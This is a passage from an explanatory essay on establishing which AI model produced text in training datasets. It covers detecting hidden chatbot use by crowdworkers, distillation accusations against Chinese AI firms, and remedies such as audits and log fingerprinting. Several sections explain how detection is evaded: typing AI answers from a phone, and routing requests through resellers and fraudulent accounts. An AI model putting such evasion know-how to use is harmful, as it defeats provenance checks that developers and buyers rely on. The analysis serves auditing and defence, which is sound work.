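Under the instructions Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI-text detectors, because they are unreliable. Reviewers should instead look for an overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. They should avoid telling workers what raised suspicion, since that would help workers hide their use of AI. Academic researchers rely on much the same clues. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 respondents had seen AI text. Of these, 28 cited an AI-like style, 28 cited unusual speed and only five had used a detector.

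Keystroke records are stronger evidence, and Xu and Malkin recommend collecting them and using questions and instructions aimed at AI. But a worker can read an AI's answer off a phone and type it in. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that pasting is one of the main clues to AI use, so blocking copy and paste can make the remaining use harder to catch.

Buyers also have a reason not to check closely for chatbot use. In the Prolific study, the summaries the classifier labelled synthetic preserved 40% of the original abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones. A firm that pays bonuses for thorough answers may therefore be rewarding workers who secretly use a chatbot.

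Even a very good check leaves too much AI use undetected to support the claim that the data was built only from earlier model generations. If one answer in a hundred still involved a model, and the cases were independent, a batch of 1,000 would have about a one in 23,000 chance of containing none. Some of the models would be old enough to be allowed, but these checks only suggest that a worker used AI and rarely reveal which model.

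Grading creates a different problem. After her first project ended, Katya took a job rating conversations between chatbots and users. If someone in that job takes the ratings from a chatbot that is too new, the corpus can still meet the claim that no such model wrote its text, but not the stronger claim that none influenced it.

### When someone hides the teacher

A company that secretly distils a competitor's model has more to lose from an accurate provenance record than a contractor who uses a chatbot, usually to save time. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a record that lists one of their models as the teacher could be evidence that the company broke its contract.

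Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says that some access came through commercial resellers, which mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers as well as write them.

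The same month, OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter described Chinese companies reaching OpenAI's models through "networks of unauthorised resellers" and third-party routers, which pass requests on to models. Taipei Times (2026) adds that an internal OpenAI review linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

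The NSA, CISA and FBI also name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. TechInformed reports that the three companies Anthropic named had not replied publicly when it published its article. AP's *China hits back at US claims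 of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer a request for comment after the September advisory.

Anthropic accepts part of the Chinese reply, calling distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies complaining about copied outputs are accused of training on other people's work without permission.

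Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic published totals and descriptions without the underlying logs. The claim about Moonshot has some outside support. Desai and colleagues found a resemblance to Claude's writing, which would fit the advisory's allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on text from Claude Fable 5.

### Why the version gets lost

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, a dataset from the campaign would contain text from at least two Claude models. A broker could accurately label it "Claude data", but a buyer couldn't tell from that label which model produced which text. The newer model may also have been unfinished when MiniMax began training its own. If a generation means a training run, that would make nearly half of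 the later data forbidden.

The company collecting the data may also record the wrong model version. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that CISA's advisory recommends sending suspected distillers to less capable models without telling them. A customer who asked for the newest model would then record it as the source of answers that an older one wrote. A reseller could make the same substitution to save money. In either case, the customer's log would look complete and consistent.

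The advisory's list of teacher models shows how hard it is to identify versions from outside. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may be counting later updates that DeepSeek sold under the same names, or their dates may be imprecise. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini", which could mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini. An auditor couldn't use the list to put the teacher and student models in chronological order.

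### Which remedies would help?

Buyers can ask for promises, inspect a seller's records, or check with the company that ran the model. Each option provides different evidence and requires cooperation from different people.

| Remedy | What it can prove | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Contract warranty | What the seller promised | The seller |
| Audit right | Whether the seller's records support the promise | The seller, its suppliers and their workers |
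| Due diligence in an acquisition | What records exist when the company changes hands | The company for sale |
| Seller certification | That the seller followed a procedure when someone checked | The seller and an independent certifier |
| Teacher-side usage log | That a particular model version produced a particular text | The company that ran the model |

A warranty is a contractual promise that lets the buyer claim money if it turns out to be false. For the ordering claim, the seller could warrant that every item either contains no AI text or came from a named model version whose weights were final by a given date. This would give the seller a financial reason to check. But only the model's developer knows when the weights were final, and the contractor may be the only person who knows she used a chatbot. An annotation firm could demand the same warranty from her, as Mercor in effect does,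 but a worker earning $45 an hour can't compensate a developer for a spoiled training run. A cautious seller will also try to limit the warranty to what it actually knows. In the ice example, that limited warranty would be true.

An audit right lets the buyer inspect the evidence. Mercor had Katya install monitoring software before she started, so firms like it may hold useful records of how people produced their answers. The contract needs to specify how long the seller must keep these records and extend the audit right to the seller's own suppliers, or the buyer may see only the broker's invoices. It should also let the buyer bring in an outside auditor. Inspecting workers' screens raises privacy concerns, and even a full recording wouldn't show whether a worker was also using a phone.

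An annotation firm could avoid some of this by giving workers an approved assistant. If the firm let contractors use Ash and logged every request, the contractors would have less reason to use an unknown chatbot in secret, and the firm could accurately record which model they used. This would suit a developer who wants good answers from permitted models, but not one who is paying for human writing.

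Acquisitions give buyers more leverage, because the seller wants the deal to close. A legal guide on Mondaq advises anyone buying an AI company to get a full inventory of its datasets and ask which model generated the synthetic ones and what that model had trained on. The guide mainly covers copyright, contract terms and quality, but the same answers would help establish the order of the model generations. It also recommends keeping version records because some model providers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers only if the customer used approved versions of the model. Still, an inventory made years later can't recover a version that nobody recorded, and the buyer will usually keep the results confidential.

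Certification would save each buyer from repeating the same inspection. A certifier could visit an annotation firm, check how it verifies workers' identities, and submit test jobs to see whether AI-written answers get through. A firm that passed would probably sell cleaner data than one that refused, but the certificate would cover only the firm's procedures and couldn't show that any particular answer was written without AI.

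### Asking the teacher's developer

A company that runs a model can record each request and answer, along with the time, the account and the exact model version. These records come from outside the seller's supply chain, so they could expose a false label that every seller had passed on in good faith. They would also show when the company had quietly substituted another model.

Cedar's developer could ask Maple's developer to search its 12 February log for the chemistry answer that "maple-latest" wrote that day. A match would show whether Maple 1 or a preview of Maple 2 had answered, which the dataset record left out. To avoid revealing its training data, Cedar's developer could send fingerprints of individual sentences for Maple's developer to compare with fingerprints of its logged answers. Matches on several long sentences would be convincing even if someone had edited the rest. The search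 would work even if a reseller had made the request, because it matches the text regardless of who the customer was.

A failed search would refute the claim that Maple wrote the answer on that date only if the log were complete and nobody had changed the text much. A match can also mislead. If a teacher asked Maple to correct the spelling in her essay, most of the sentences in its output would be hers, so the auditor needs the prompt as well as the answer. The model's developer might also alter a log to embarrass a rival, though it couldn't easily do so later if it published a daily fingerprint of the log.

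The search also requires knowing whom to ask. Cedar's records list a person as the author of the ice answer, so the auditor would have to send the fingerprints to every company that runs a model to discover Birch's part in it. Open-weight models have no central log to search. A company that deletes its customers' conversations would also have nothing to search unless it kept their fingerprints.

Companies already study their logs. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to spot customers who seem to be extracting reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Such logs can show who requested an answer, but not whether it later entered a corpus. To check that, the auditor also needs the student's corpus, and the student's developer may be reluctant to help a competitor find evidence of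 a broken contract. Both sides might be more willing to take part if the teacher's developer agreed to use the results only to settle the question of order and not to sue over them.
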